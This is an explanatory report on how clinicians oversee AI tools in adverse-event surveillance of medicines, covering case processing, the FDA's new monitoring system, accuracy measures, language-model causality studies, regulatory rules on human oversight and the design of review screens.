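# Clinician oversight of automated adverse-event surveillance: how review interfaces work and how well they keep people in control

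## What is adverse-event surveillance, and where do clinicians come into it?

Adverse-event surveillance is the continuing search for harm from medicines already in use. Trials before approval usually enrol a few thousand patients and leave out many of the frailest, so a reaction that affects one patient in ten thousand is usually found only after the medicine is on the market. Drug companies, regulators and hospitals therefore collect reports of suspected harm, look for patterns in them and act on what they find, for example by changing a label or withdrawing a product. This work is part of pharmacovigilance, the detection, assessment, understanding and prevention of harm from medicines. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), begins its history of the field with the thalidomide disaster of the late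 1950s and early 1960s, after which the World Health Organization (WHO) set up an international monitoring programme in 1968. CIOMS is a Geneva body whose working groups of regulators, companies and academics write much of the field's guidance.

For decades people did nearly all of this work by hand, but software now reads, sorts and codes part of the material. Clinicians send in many of the reports and judge what a case means medically, and more and more of them check the software's output.

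### Events, reactions and signals

An adverse event is any harmful or unwanted medical occurrence after a patient takes a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. Someone who breaks a leg in a car crash a week after starting an antibiotic has had an adverse event. An adverse drug reaction is an adverse event that the medicine is at least reasonably suspected of causing. When doctors or patients report an event unprompted, regulators by convention treat it as a suspected reaction, because choosing to report it implies a link to the medicine.

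A signal is information suggesting a new or changed link between a medicine and an event that deserves investigation. It usually concerns many patients, though one striking case can be enough. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a quarterly list of potential signals, and it stresses in *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* that a listed product is under evaluation. The FDA has not concluded at that point that the product carries the risk.

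### The life of a case report

In an invented example, a family doctor telephones a drug company to report that a woman of 71 began taking its new painkiller two weeks ago, vomited blood on Sunday and is now in hospital. The call becomes a valid case report (in full, an individual case safety report) if it supplies an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and an adverse event. An age, a sex or a set of initials is usually enough to make someone identifiable, provided there is reason to think that a real person exists. If any of the four elements is missing, the company keeps the record and asks the reporter for it.

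Meanwhile a hospital pharmacist reports the same bleed to the regulator, and the woman's daughter fills in a web form. One patient now has three records, and a person or a program has to spot the duplicates. *Artificial Intelligence-based Deduplication Algorithm for Classification of Duplicate Reports*, from the US health department (HHS), the FDA's parent, describes the FDA's two-stage method. Language-processing software first extracts clinical features from the free-text account. The program then combines them with the structured fields in a probabilistic record linkage, which estimates how likely it is that two records describe the same patient. In this kind of matching, agreement on a rare detail counts for more than agreement on a common one, such as the patient being female.

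The next step is coding, in which a person or a program replaces the doctor's words, "threw up blood", with a standard term from MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. MedDRA is a hierarchy that runs from tens of thousands of everyday phrases up to a couple of dozen organ systems. The right term here is haematemesis. If the coder enters "vomiting" instead, the report stays in the database, but anyone who later searches for bleeding will miss it.

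Someone then has to decide whether the event is serious, a regulatory category that covers death, danger to life, hospital admission, lasting disability, birth defect and other medically important events. Seriousness is different from severity, so a mild heart attack is serious if it leads to a night in hospital, while a severe headache that passes in an afternoon is not. The woman's case is serious because she was admitted, which helps determine how fast the company must report it.

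Causality assessment is the judgement of how likely it is that the medicine caused the event. Reviewers consider the timing, what happened when the patient stopped the medicine, and other possible explanations. The woman also takes low-dose aspirin, which can cause stomach bleeding by itself. Some reviewers use a checklist such as the Naranjo scale, which has ten weighted questions and classifies a case as doubtful, possible, probable or definite based on the total score. Others rely on structured clinical opinion. Two competent physicians can disagree about a case like hers, and a missing fact, such as whether she took the aspirin that week, can affect the result more than the choice of method.

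The company then submits the report electronically. The FDA structures its drug database on E2B, an international standard for the content of these reports, and codes the events in MedDRA terminology, so a report from one country can move to another country's system with its fields intact. Many reports also reach VigiBase, the WHO's global database.

Only now does the woman's case join others in signal detection. One of the older statistics is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares how often an event turns up among reports on one medicine with how often it turns up among reports on all the rest:

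PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports that pair the medicine with the event, *b* the medicine's other reports, *c* the reports of the event with other medicines, and *d* all remaining reports. Suppose 200 reports name the painkiller and 10 of them mention vomiting blood, while 1,000 of the 100,000 reports on other medicines mention it. The shares are 5% and 1%, so the ratio is 5. If four of the ten turn out to be duplicates, the painkiller's share drops to 6 in 196 and the ratio to about 3.1. An error in the duplicate check, which looks like clerical work, therefore changes what the safety scientist sees months later.

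A high ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't give the rate at which patients suffer the event, because the reports don't show how many people took the medicine. The FDA warns users of its database that reports may be duplicated or incomplete, that nobody has verified their contents, and that a report does not show that the product caused the event. According to FDA's *Natural Language Processing Oct 2025 Webinar* (2025), age was missing from 22% of reports in 2002 and from 44% in 2018, which makes it harder to monitor adverse events in children.

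### Who the reviewer is

"Reviewer" here means the person who checks the software's output, and that person's training depends on the setting.

In a company safety department, case processors, many of them nurses, pharmacists or life-science graduates, enter and code the report. A safety physician usually does the medical assessment, especially for serious cases. The department works case by case because the company must report each qualifying case to the regulator.

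Regulators focus more on patterns across cases. The FDA's safety evaluators, many of them pharmacists, read individual narratives when a series of cases looks interesting, and physicians and epidemiologists join them when a signal needs evaluation. US law directs the agency to screen its database every two weeks, according to the FDA's signals page. If evaluation supports a signal, the agency can require a new warning or a risk-management programme, or ask for more data.

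Hospitals start from the patient's record, often when no one has reported a problem. Software searches the record for signs of harm, such as a dose of naloxone (the antidote to opioids) or a blood test showing dangerously slow clotting. A pharmacist or nurse commonly reviews the flagged record first, and a physician confirms whether the medicine did harm. Unlike the other two kinds of reviewer, hospital reviewers have the full chart and often have access to the patient. Their finding may change treatment the same day, and it may never become a case report.

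### Why all three turn to automation

Before it consolidated its systems, the FDA processed about 6 million adverse-event reports a year in seven databases, at a running cost of roughly $37 million. Those reports covered devices, vaccines, foods, cosmetics, tobacco and animal products as well as medicines. Robert Ball, an FDA drug-safety official, gave a narrower figure of more than 2 million reports a year, and rising. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, quoted him as describing a "very manual process" of intake, evaluation, follow-up and distribution. If a trained person spent ten minutes on each of 2 million reports, reading them all once would take some 330,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about 190 people, not counting follow-up on missing details such as a patient's age.

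Companies also receive more reports as more products are approved and more patients use them. CIOMS cites tighter regulation and the COVID-19 pandemic as further causes of the increase. Hospitals have a different problem, because most harm is never reported. Drug-safety researchers writing in The Scientist estimate that only about 10% of adverse events are reported. Finding the rest means searching more records than any ward pharmacist could search by hand.

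CIOMS traces the first routine use of simple AI in the field to the late 1990s, when monitoring centres began using proportional-reporting statistics to direct specialists' attention. Its list of publicly documented systems now in routine use includes ones that code medicine names in VigiBase, detect duplicate reports there and at the FDA, triage individual case reports at the Swedish Medical Products Agency and some companies, and screen literature for the European database EudraVigilance. CIOMS also cautions that much of the published research never got past experiments or pilots, and that companies largely buy their AI from vendors who do not describe it publicly. Companies file most of the reports that reach the FDA, so there is little public information about the software that first processes most cases.

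### The FDA's new system and its AI

The FDA launched its Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) on 11 March 2026. At launch it took in reports on drugs, biologics, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food, and the FDA planned to add devices, human foods and tobacco products by the end of May. The public can search reports as they arrive instead of waiting for quarterly releases. Companies' duty to submit reports did not change, as the law firm Morgan Lewis told its clients in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026).

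The FDA's launch announcement for AEMS quotes the agency's chief AI officer but names no AI function. The University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service reported in CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* that AI would power the platform, but that it was unclear how anyone would check reports for credibility in real time. The FDA's own page on the system describes a narrower use of AI, "AI-based redaction and digitization tools", which remove personal details and turn documents into usable data. The same passage mentions case-processing workflows and analytics but doesn't say that they use AI.

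According to a market-research notice from the FDA (2025), the planned central processing would run on LifeSphere MultiVigilance, a commercial case-management product already used for drug reports. Another tool, ThinkTrends Document AI, would provide machine-learning "document conversion". The agency listed this tool among its existing intake channels, alongside web forms, an electronic gateway and paper.

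The stronger claim dates from 16 April, when ThinkTrends (2026) announced that its "agentic" platform had gone live at a "U.S. Federal Health Agency"; another version of the release names the FDA. ("Agentic" usually describes software that carries out a chain of steps by itself.) *ThinkTrends' Agentic AI Goes Live At FDA, Processing Adverse Event Reports* (Deswal, 2026) appeared in the trade press on 28 April. The company says the platform extracts information from emailed forms, scanned PDFs and handwritten reports, then classifies it, codes it and converts it into structured records.

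The FDA's notice and its page on the system both support the claim that AI converts unstructured documents at intake. ThinkTrends is the only source for the classifying and coding, and "classified" could mean anything from sorting by product type to marking a case as serious. The FDA does not use the word "agentic" in its launch announcement, its notice or its page. The six to seven million reports in ThinkTrends' release are the agency's total across all databases, not the tool's own workload, and reports that companies file as structured electronic messages need no conversion from a scan. ThinkTrends gives no accuracy figures and does not mention human review. Neither ThinkTrends nor the FDA claims that the software assesses causality, a task that FDA officials said in Citeline's *AI and Adverse Events* still needed human expertise.

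The status of two other FDA tools is uncertain. CIOMS counts duplicate detection in the agency's drug database as routine, but HHS's 2024 inventory listed the algorithm at the "Implementation and Assessment" stage, with no implementation date. The same inventory (HHS, 2024) listed InfoViP, which extracts clinical concepts from case narratives and displays them in time order for a human reader, as still in acquisition or development. Either tool's status may have changed since. The researchers in The Scientist asked the FDA to document and validate its AI for signal detection, but the agency's public description of AEMS does not identify any such AI.

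### In the loop, on the loop, in command

With any of these tools, much depends on where in the process a person steps in. CIOMS calls a system human-in-the-loop when the decision results from an interaction between person and machine. For example, the software fills in "haematemesis", and the case waits until a pharmacist accepts or changes the term, so a person can intervene in every decision. In a human-on-the-loop system, the machine makes the decision or returns a result by itself, and a person checks it. The software might code the whole day's intake and pass the cases on, while the pharmacist looks at a sample or watches for odd patterns. An error outside the sample stays in the case as it moves on.

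CIOMS's vocabulary also includes human-in-command. In its 2019 ethics guidelines, the European Commission's expert group on AI defined this as the ability to oversee a system's overall activity and decide whether, when and how to use it. In a company, that authority might lie with the head of drug safety, who can switch off the coding tool without reviewing individual cases. One organisation may combine these arrangements, keeping a person in the loop for deaths and on the loop for minor rashes.

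CIOMS bases the choice on risk, meaning how much harm a wrong output could do and whether the software runs unchecked. Its working group suggests starting with a high share of in-the-loop review and reducing that share as measured performance increases confidence in the software. However, these labels describe a person's position in the process, so a pharmacist who accepts every suggested term without reading the narrative still formally counts as in the loop. The public descriptions of the FDA's document conversion do not specify even a person's position.

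### Measuring what the software gets right

In an invented example, software screens 10,000 records for one kind of event, which a perfect reviewer would find in 200 of them.

| | Event present | Event absent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software flags the record | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Software screens the record out | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of target events that the system finds, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of event-free records that it does not flag, here 9,310 of 9,800, or 95%. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged records that contain the event, here 180 of 670, or about 27%. So even though sensitivity and specificity are both high, a reviewer checking the flagged records sees nearly three false alarms for every true event.

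The positive predictive value is low because the event is rare. If 2,000 of the 10,000 records held the event and the software performed just as well, it would flag 1,800 true events and 400 false ones, and the positive predictive value would rise to 82%. Tests on rare events often need a set with extra positive cases added, as CIOMS acknowledges, so the positive predictive value that a vendor or researcher reports from such a set will be higher than the tool would achieve in ordinary use. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because the software in the table is right 94.9% of the time, while a program that flagged nothing would be right 98% of the time.

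The 20 missed events were among the 9,330 records that the software screened out, or about one in every 467. Even a careful reviewer will not find them if they see only the records the software flags.

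## Which steps can software take over, and what must a clinician still decide?

Software can take over a step in case handling when its mistakes are rare, minor or easy to correct. The steps range from removing a patient's name from a report, which takes hardly any clinical judgement, to deciding that a medicine needs a new warning, which takes a great deal. Duplicate detection, coding, data extraction and the assessment of seriousness and causality fall somewhere between. In *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*, FDA officials Ball and Dal Pan (2022) surveyed published results for several of these steps and concluded that software could usefully help but generally did not perform well enough for complete automation. Newer work has concentrated on causality.

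### Redaction, duplicates and coding

The worst redaction error is to leave a patient's name in a report. A name can't be made private again once it is public, and the FDA now lets the public search reports as they arrive, which leaves little time to catch a mistake. Removing too much can damage the medical content, but this is a smaller problem because the agency or company still holds the original. For example, a crude program might delete the two surnames in Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a dangerous skin reaction. CIOMS's survey of published tools includes automated name removal but gives no error rate for it. Checking redactions requires careful reading more than clinical training.

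Duplicate-detection software can miss a duplicate, which counts one patient twice and inflates the reporting ratio, as it did for the invented painkiller. It can also wrongly merge two patients into one, which matters most when a suspicion is based on only a few cases. Staff can undo either mistake as long as the database keeps both records. CIOMS does not expect any tool to find every duplicate in a very large database, and it judges that missed duplicates have little or no effect on patient safety. It also reports that machine learning and probabilistic record linkage outperform fixed rules, although fixed rules are more common because they are easier to set up.

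A coding error causes harm later, when a search misses the case, as with the vomited blood coded as plain "vomiting". The record keeps the reporter's own words, so anyone who rereads the case can correct the term, but no one has a reason to reread it if the search doesn't find it. A program that has learned a wrong match will repeat it whenever the phrase recurs, whereas a tired coder may make the mistake only once. That repetition makes the program's errors easier to correct in bulk once someone has spotted them. Trained coders can handle most of the exceptions and ask a clinician when the words are medically ambiguous, for example when "collapsed" might mean a faint, a seizure or a cardiac arrest.

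### Extracting the facts and judging seriousness

Data extraction means finding facts in free text, such as the dose or the date of the first symptom, and entering them in the right fields. Ball and Dal Pan compared systems by their F1 score, which combines precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity):

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a system reaches 1 only if it misses no events and raises no false alarms. The screening software in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 90% and a positive predictive value of 27%, so it would score about 0.41. A system with those two figures swapped would get the same score, although it would miss nearly three-quarters of the events. A safety department needs to see both figures, because in most of its work a missed event is worse than a false alarm.

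In the industry study of case processing that Ball and Dal Pan cite, F1 scores reached 0.91 for the reporter's occupation but fell as low as 0.36 for the sentences describing the adverse event, the part a clinician would most want to be right. Those systems predate today's language models, which probably read free text better, but CIOMS warns that generative models can produce coherent, convincing but false statements that may deceive the person checking them. An extraction error is easy to correct if the reviewer opens the source document but hard to notice otherwise. Some extraction is simple enough to run routinely. By 2022 the FDA already had software in production that took patients' ages from the narratives, which helps because reporters often leave the age field empty.

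Deciding whether a case is serious is partly clerical, such as checking whether the report mentions a hospital admission. The category of "other medically important events" takes more judgement, for instance when a patient has a seizure at home and recovers without being admitted. A seriousness classifier in Ball and Dal Pan's survey achieved F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.79. In the EU, a company has 15 days to report a serious case and 90 days for a non-serious one, so a serious case that software marks as non-serious may wait for weeks and miss its deadline. Correcting the classification afterwards is easy but doesn't undo the delay. CIOMS uses this failure as an example of when to reintroduce human review. The company would have people check every case classified as non-serious until it had understood and dealt with the fault.

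### Causality

A wrong causality assessment may lead a safety department to dismiss a real reaction or spend time on a coincidence. The department can revise its judgement when new facts arrive, but only if someone has a reason to reopen the case. Ball and Dal Pan cite a tool called MONARCSi, whose assessments matched those of safety professionals at the drug company Roche with an F1 score of 0.71.

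Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, on 723 reports from the FDA's database. Three pharmacy master's students and a physician from the drug company Novo Nordisk had scored the reports on the Naranjo scale and settled their disagreements by consensus. The model chose the same final category as the assessors in 45.0% of cases, and its total scores barely correlated with theirs (r = 0.08). They differed partly because of how they scored the question of whether the event followed the medicine. The reports rarely gave treatment dates, so the assessors scored this question zero in 99% of cases, while the model often inferred the timing from context and gave two points.

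Agreement rose to 72.0% when the researchers tuned the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary. No single temperature worked better across all cases, so they chose one for each case based on how closely the model's output matched the experts' own scores and reasoning. A safety department has no expert answer for a new case, so it couldn't tune the model this way without first doing the assessment it hoped to automate. Some of the researchers work for Novo Nordisk and Pfizer, which would both benefit from cheaper case processing.

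A newer, more elaborate design, described in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026), divided the work among four "agents", language models that each had a narrow task. The literature agent retrieved up to three articles on the medicine and the event and summarised them. The label agent checked whether the US product label already listed the event. A third agent classified the event as a sign, which others can observe or measure, or a symptom, which only the patient feels. The fourth combined the case details with the literature summary and wrote a causality report.

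A junior assessor, not MARCA, scored each of the ten Naranjo questions after reading the agents' output. For the comparison, a junior assessor had scored the cases without MARCA, and a senior pharmacovigilance expert had reviewed those scores and agreed a final version. The researchers don't say whether the same person did both rounds of junior scoring. If so, that alone could have raised the agreement between the two sets of scores.

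The test covered 215 reports, which yielded 1,562 drug–event pairs because a report can name several medicines and several events. The final category matched the experts' in 79.4% of pairs (95% confidence interval 71.8% to 85.3%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.587.

| Experts' category | Doubtful with MARCA | Possible with MARCA | Probable with MARCA | Total |
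|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Doubtful | 765 | 100 | 2 | 867 |
| Possible | 195 | 470 | 20 | 685 |
| Probable | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Labelling every pair "doubtful" would have matched the experts 56% of the time, so MARCA's 79.4% is a real but moderate improvement. The 195 pairs in the second row are the most worrying for surveillance. The MARCA-assisted assessor called the link doubtful in 28% of the pairs that the experts considered possible reactions. The test also included only ten probable pairs and no definite ones, so it shows very little about how the system handles strong evidence.

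The results for individual questions also need careful interpretation. Agreement was perfect on five questions, including those on drug levels in the blood and on what happened when the patient took the medicine again, because the reports lacked this information and both sides scored zero every time. Agreement on objective evidence was 96.8%, but the agent judged only the event term, so vomiting blood would presumably count as an objective sign even if no one had examined the patient.

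Agreement was lowest on whether something else could have caused the event (85.4%, kappa 0.269). This is the aspirin question in the painkiller case, and it arguably needs a clinician most. The MARCA-assisted score was lower than the experts' in 205 pairs and higher in 23. The average totals, 0.48 with MARCA and 0.74 for the experts, were close to the boundary between "doubtful" (zero or less) and "possible" (one to four). With so many pairs near that boundary, a point or two on this question can change the category. Lopez and colleagues do not claim that MARCA found true alternative causes that the experts had overlooked.

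They also tried retrieving similar cases that experts had already scored and giving them to the system. On 60 pairs, agreement with the experts rose from 65.0% to 83.3% about alternative causes and from 18.3% to 100% about objective evidence. However, the researchers had picked those pairs because the system's first attempt disagreed with the experts, and the example cases came from the same set of reports. They also could not confirm from the original logs that the stored scores came from the retrieval runs. These results do little more than justify a proper test.

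Two further features of the main test limit what a safety department can conclude from it. One report supplied 371 of the 1,562 pairs, nearly a quarter. MARCA and the experts also worked from summaries that a program assembled from database fields, without the reporter's original account. Lopez and colleagues present MARCA as support for expert judgement, not a replacement for it. Sessa is an author of both language-model studies, so the field still lacks an independent replication. Newer models than those in either study may do better, but they still could not supply treatment dates that were never recorded.

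### Signal assessment

A missed signal is the hardest error to correct, because a safety team that recognises a reaction a year late can't undo the harm to patients who took the medicine in the meantime. CIOMS calls the late detection of a very serious signal during mass use of a product a "black swan" event, which is very rare but could have dramatic consequences for public health. A false signal wastes investigators' time, and a mistaken warning may lead patients to avoid a medicine they need.

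Software has long helped safety scientists decide where to look first. Newer models also consider the reports' quality and spread across countries, or try to recognise cases that fit a medical definition. When the FDA tried to recognise such cases in reports of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after H1N1 influenza vaccination, its best program had an F1 score of 0.758 measured against human experts. Programs that picked out reports with enough information for a causality assessment scored above 0.80. Ball and Dal Pan would expect a score close to 1 for any task in which a misclassification could hide an important signal.

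Deciding what a group of cases means requires knowledge from outside the reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug. After only a few cases, experts attributed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a dangerous brain infection, to the drug. They reasoned that the infection was very rare, that the drug could plausibly suppress the immune system, and that the infectious agent was present. A clinician can make that argument from a handful of reports, and a regulator can question it before changing a label.

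### Why FDA reviewers accepted one tool and rejected another

Most of *Trust but Verify* is about why the FDA's safety reviewers at first made only limited use of tools the agency had built to help them. The tools seemed accurate enough, and reviewers had helped to specify and test them. Ball and colleagues explain the limited acceptance using Diffusion of Innovations, a theory of how new ideas and technologies spread. According to the theory, people adopt something more readily if it improves on what they have, fits the way they work and is simple to understand, and if they can try it and see the benefit for themselves.

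The duplicate detector had most of these advantages. Reviewers already considered duplicates a common nuisance and used spreadsheets to look for them. The developers matched the program's clinical features to those reviewers compared themselves, and displayed them so that reviewers could see why the program had paired two reports. All safety reviewers could then test it on their own cases for six months. Most said they were likely or very likely to use it. One said it had found duplicates they would have missed, though it had probably saved no time. Several kept their manual method and used the program as a second check instead of handing the task over to it.

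Reviewers were less receptive to the causality program. Its developers proposed that reviewers start with the reports it rated most likely to be true reactions. But reviewers did not normally rank reports and still had to assess every one in the series, so the program only added a step. The developers also proposed a simpler option, which was to separate reports with enough information to assess from those without. Reviewers feared that this would make them miss an important case, and asked to see the algorithm's components instead of its final verdict. They disliked that it relied on features a human reviewer would not use, and pointed out that it left out outside clinical knowledge, such as what they know about a patient's earlier illnesses and other medicines.

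Ball and colleagues find that causality judgement is itself poorly defined, and that this deeper problem underlies these objections. Reviewers agree on what to consider, such as timing and other explanations, but nobody has fully set out how to combine these considerations. A developer therefore has no complete procedure to program and no standard for checking the program's reasoning.

The training labels show the difficulty. Three adjudicators rated reports on a five-point scale. When the researchers reduced the scale to two groups (certain, probable or possible in one, unlikely or unassessable in the other), all three adjudicators agreed on 61% of reports. Three coin tosses would all match 25% of the time. On average, two adjudicators agreed on about 74% of reports, because whenever the three were split, one of the three possible pairs still agreed.

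*Trust but Verify* is a viewpoint article, mostly by FDA staff involved in the work, who applied the theory retrospectively. It explains why people accepted a tool but doesn't show whether the tool improved their decisions. The reviewers who rejected the causality program may have been protecting patients or turning down useful help, and the article reports no trial that could show which. The FDA has kept the idea open, and its 2023 discussion paper listed potential uses of AI that included rating reports by their likelihood of a causal link and determining seriousness.

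### The FDA's risk matrix

In January 2025, the FDA set out a more formal approach to risk in draft guidance on AI that supports regulatory decisions about medicines. As CIOMS summarises it, a company first defines the question the model will help answer and the model's "context of use", meaning its exact role and scope. The company then rates the risk, plans how to establish that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that use.

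The risk rating combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much weight the model's output carries relative to the other evidence behind a decision. Decision consequence is how serious the harm would be if the decision were wrong. Experts rate the two separately, and the model's risk increases with either. A model that works alone on a decision with dangerous consequences gets the highest risk rating.

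Duplicate detection shows how the rating works. If the software proposes pairs of reports and a pharmacist compares them before merging, the software's influence is low. The consequence of an error is usually modest too, so the task rates as fairly low risk. If the company lets the software merge reports by itself, the software's influence becomes high while the consequence stays the same, and the risk rises to around medium.

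Errors in judging seriousness have high consequences because they can delay an urgent report. If a program classifies cases as non-serious and no one reads them before the deadline, its influence is also high. Its influence is lower if a nurse reads each narrative and treats the program's answer as one piece of evidence, but an error would still be as consequential, so the task deserves closer testing than duplicate detection. These ratings depend on expert judgement, and another team might rate the tasks somewhat differently.

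The matrix can understate a program's influence, because a company will usually rate influence from the planned workflow, where the nurse makes the decision. If in practice she accepts every suggestion, the program has as much influence as it would have without her. An accurate rating therefore requires evidence of how often reviewers disagree with the software and whether they are right when they do.

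The FDA's guidance was still a draft when CIOMS reported on it in 2025, and the agency may have revised or finalized it since. A draft does not bind companies. CIOMS notes that the guidance excludes AI used for operational efficiency, and a company could describe much of its case-processing software that way.

### What the rules require

No EU or US rule lists the pharmacovigilance tasks that only a clinician may perform. The CIOMS report, which is expert guidance without legal force, comes closest to a general principle by treating some human oversight as always necessary. If a company wants to run any major or supporting process with nobody in or on the loop, CIOMS expects it to justify this with a risk assessment and have measures ready to limit harm. The company should document that assessment along with its test results, its criteria for increasing or reducing checks, and a plan for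 continuing the work if the software fails.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which has legal force, requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output, called automation bias in the article.

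Whether this applies to drug-safety software is unsettled. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it falls under certain product laws, such as those for medical devices, or if it serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as recruitment. The list does not name pharmacovigilance. A hospital program that warns of harm to a particular patient may well count as a medical device, while a company's coding tool seems less likely to. CIOMS expects that companies will need to assess each system individually, with legal advice where appropriate.

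*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reported that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, Article 14 of the Act is a guide to what regulators will expect but not yet an enforceable duty.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) classifies uses of AI independently of the Act's categories. Its reflection paper, completed in September 2024, distinguishes uses with "high patient risk", which affect patient safety, from uses with "high regulatory impact", which substantially affect a regulator's decision. According to CIOMS, the EMA accepts that pharmacovigilance may allow more flexible modelling than other fields, for example in signal detection, but the company that holds the marketing authorisation must validate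 its models, monitor and document their performance, and include them in its pharmacovigilance system. In January 2026 the EMA and the FDA published joint principles of good AI practice, which are broad guidance and create no separate legal duties.

Legal responsibility stays with the company, even if a vendor built the software. EU law also requires the company to appoint a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance. This person must live and work in the EU and is responsible for setting up and maintaining the company's safety system. If they have no medical training, the company must provide someone medically trained to assist them. The system must therefore include a clinician, but a clinician need not read every case. Because the qualified person answers for the system, they are in an awkward position if the vendor will not explain how its model works.

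In the US, companies must have written procedures for receiving, evaluating and reporting adverse events, but they generally don't have to submit their case-processing algorithms to the FDA for approval. Ball and Dal Pan wrote in 2022 that the agency had not endorsed any particular method or minimum score. In their view, the organisation running the process could decide whether to use an imperfect algorithm, provided that people and software together perform at least as well as the people did alone. They also called for a new formal validation each time a developer retrains the algorithm. Since June 2024, the FDA has run a programme in which companies can discuss their drug-safety AI with the agency.

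### The case for less human review

People who want less human review point out that manual work is also inconsistent. CIOMS, whose working group included both drug-company staff and regulators, says that humans and algorithms are both imperfect. Three FDA adjudicators all agreed on only 61% of reports, so it seems unfair to demand near-perfection from a program. Checking also takes time that Ball and Dal Pan would rather have experts spend on complex public-health questions than on extracting facts from narratives, and CIOMS notes that a poor tool can create more manual work than it saves. Some of those who argue for automation profit from it, including ThinkTrends, the vendor of the FDA's intake software, but that doesn't weaken the argument about inconsistency.

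This disagreement alone does not justify automation, though. If experts disagree this much, nobody has a reliable set of correct answers for testing the software, and a developer's report of 80% agreement shows only how closely the program matches one particular panel. A faulty program can also make the same mistake in thousands of cases, whereas different people tend to make different mistakes, some of which a second reader or a follow-up call may catch. CIOMS warns that even a program that starts out well can deteriorate over time.

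Reducing human review may also be hard to reverse. CIOMS expects automation to leave companies with smaller and less experienced safety teams, and compares this to the effect of moving work offshore. A company that has to take a task back after a software failure will need people who still know how to do it.

Ball and Dal Pan suggest two practical signs that software may be ready to work alone: experts who examine its errors find no obvious pattern, and the errors resemble ordinary differences of opinion between experts, not plain blunders. MARCA does not yet show the first sign. On alternative causes, the question that most needs clinical judgement, about nine in ten of its disagreements with the experts went in the same direction.

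## What does the reviewer see and do, from incoming case to sign-off?

Reviewers in a company safety department usually work in a case-management program, and most of these programs follow roughly the same sequence. The reviewer picks a case from a queue, checks the fields that the software has filled in, corrects them and passes the case to a second person for sign-off. To catch an extraction error, the reviewer has to compare the software's entry with what the reporter wrote, and the screen can make that comparison easy or nearly impossible.

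### The queue

Each row of the queue is one case and typically shows the medicine, the reported event, the date the company received the report and the days left before the report must reach the regulator. Departments usually put serious cases with little time left at the top, so if software classifies seriousness, it also affects how soon anyone opens the case. Some programs add a confidence score, which CIOMS describes as a way to flag uncertain output for human review.

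Some cases come from scientific articles, which companies must also search for adverse events. According to DIA Global Forum's *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*, safety teams still do most of this work by hand. Existing software helps prioritise the search results. A reviewer then decides whether the abstract contains a reportable adverse event or information about a pregnancy, and whether the full article matters for signal detection.

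### The document and the fields

When the reviewer opens a case, the most useful layout puts the source document on one side and the extracted fields on the other. The source may be an email, a scanned form or a hospital letter. The fields cover the patient, each medicine with its dose and dates, each event with its MedDRA term, the test results and the outcome. A case can have several dozen fields, so a good screen links each one to the sentence that supports it. If the reviewer clicks a medicine's stop date, the letter scrolls to the right line and highlights it.

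A link saves the reviewer from searching, but only for facts the software has extracted. If the software missed a second medicine on page three, the reviewer has no field to click and nothing pointing to that page, so they still need to read the whole narrative. Ball and Dal Pan point out that the narrative often contains valuable information missing from the structured fields, and it typically includes most of the details that matter for causality.

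Highlighting may mark the evidence for a field, or it may mark the words that most influenced a model's classification, whether or not they were good evidence. CIOMS gives an unpublished example of the second kind, in which a triage program was marking some serious cases as non-serious. Safety experts used LIME, a method that estimates which words affect a model's output, and found that the program was relying on the name of the medicine because it had learned that over-the-counter products rarely cause serious events. The highlighting helped them find this flaw, but a reviewer who took the highlighted words for evidence would have misread it.

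Foreign-language reports add a third text, the translation. CIOMS describes a company and its vendor that introduced an AI translation assistant in 2021. Human translators edit its drafts on screen, and the system stores every edit for retraining. Fewer than 10% of drafts now need correction. Translators still check every draft, although the team is considering checking only a sample. In such a workflow, the fields should link to the original as well as the translation. Otherwise, a physician who reads only English would have no sign that a date was mistranslated.

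### Missing data, conflicts and possible duplicates

An empty field can mean that the reporter did not know the answer, that nobody asked, or that the software missed it. The reviewer needs to know which, because the first may leave nothing more to find out, the second requires a phone call, and the third requires another look at the document. The current version of the E2B standard has separate codes for "asked but unknown" and "not asked", but a program can only fill them in correctly if someone has recorded whether the question was asked.

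Software can fill some gaps from the narrative. In its October 2025 webinar, the FDA reported that this approach reduced missing data by 33%. For weight, race and ethnicity, the software had high specificity but low sensitivity, so it rarely supplied a value that wasn't in the narrative but often missed one that was. The presenters noted that software can't extract information the reporter never gave.

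When sources conflict, the screen should show each value with its source. For example, if a hospital letter gives the dose as 40 mg and the patient's web form gives it as 20 mg, the reviewer should see both. If the program picks one value and hides the other, the reviewer has no reason to question it.

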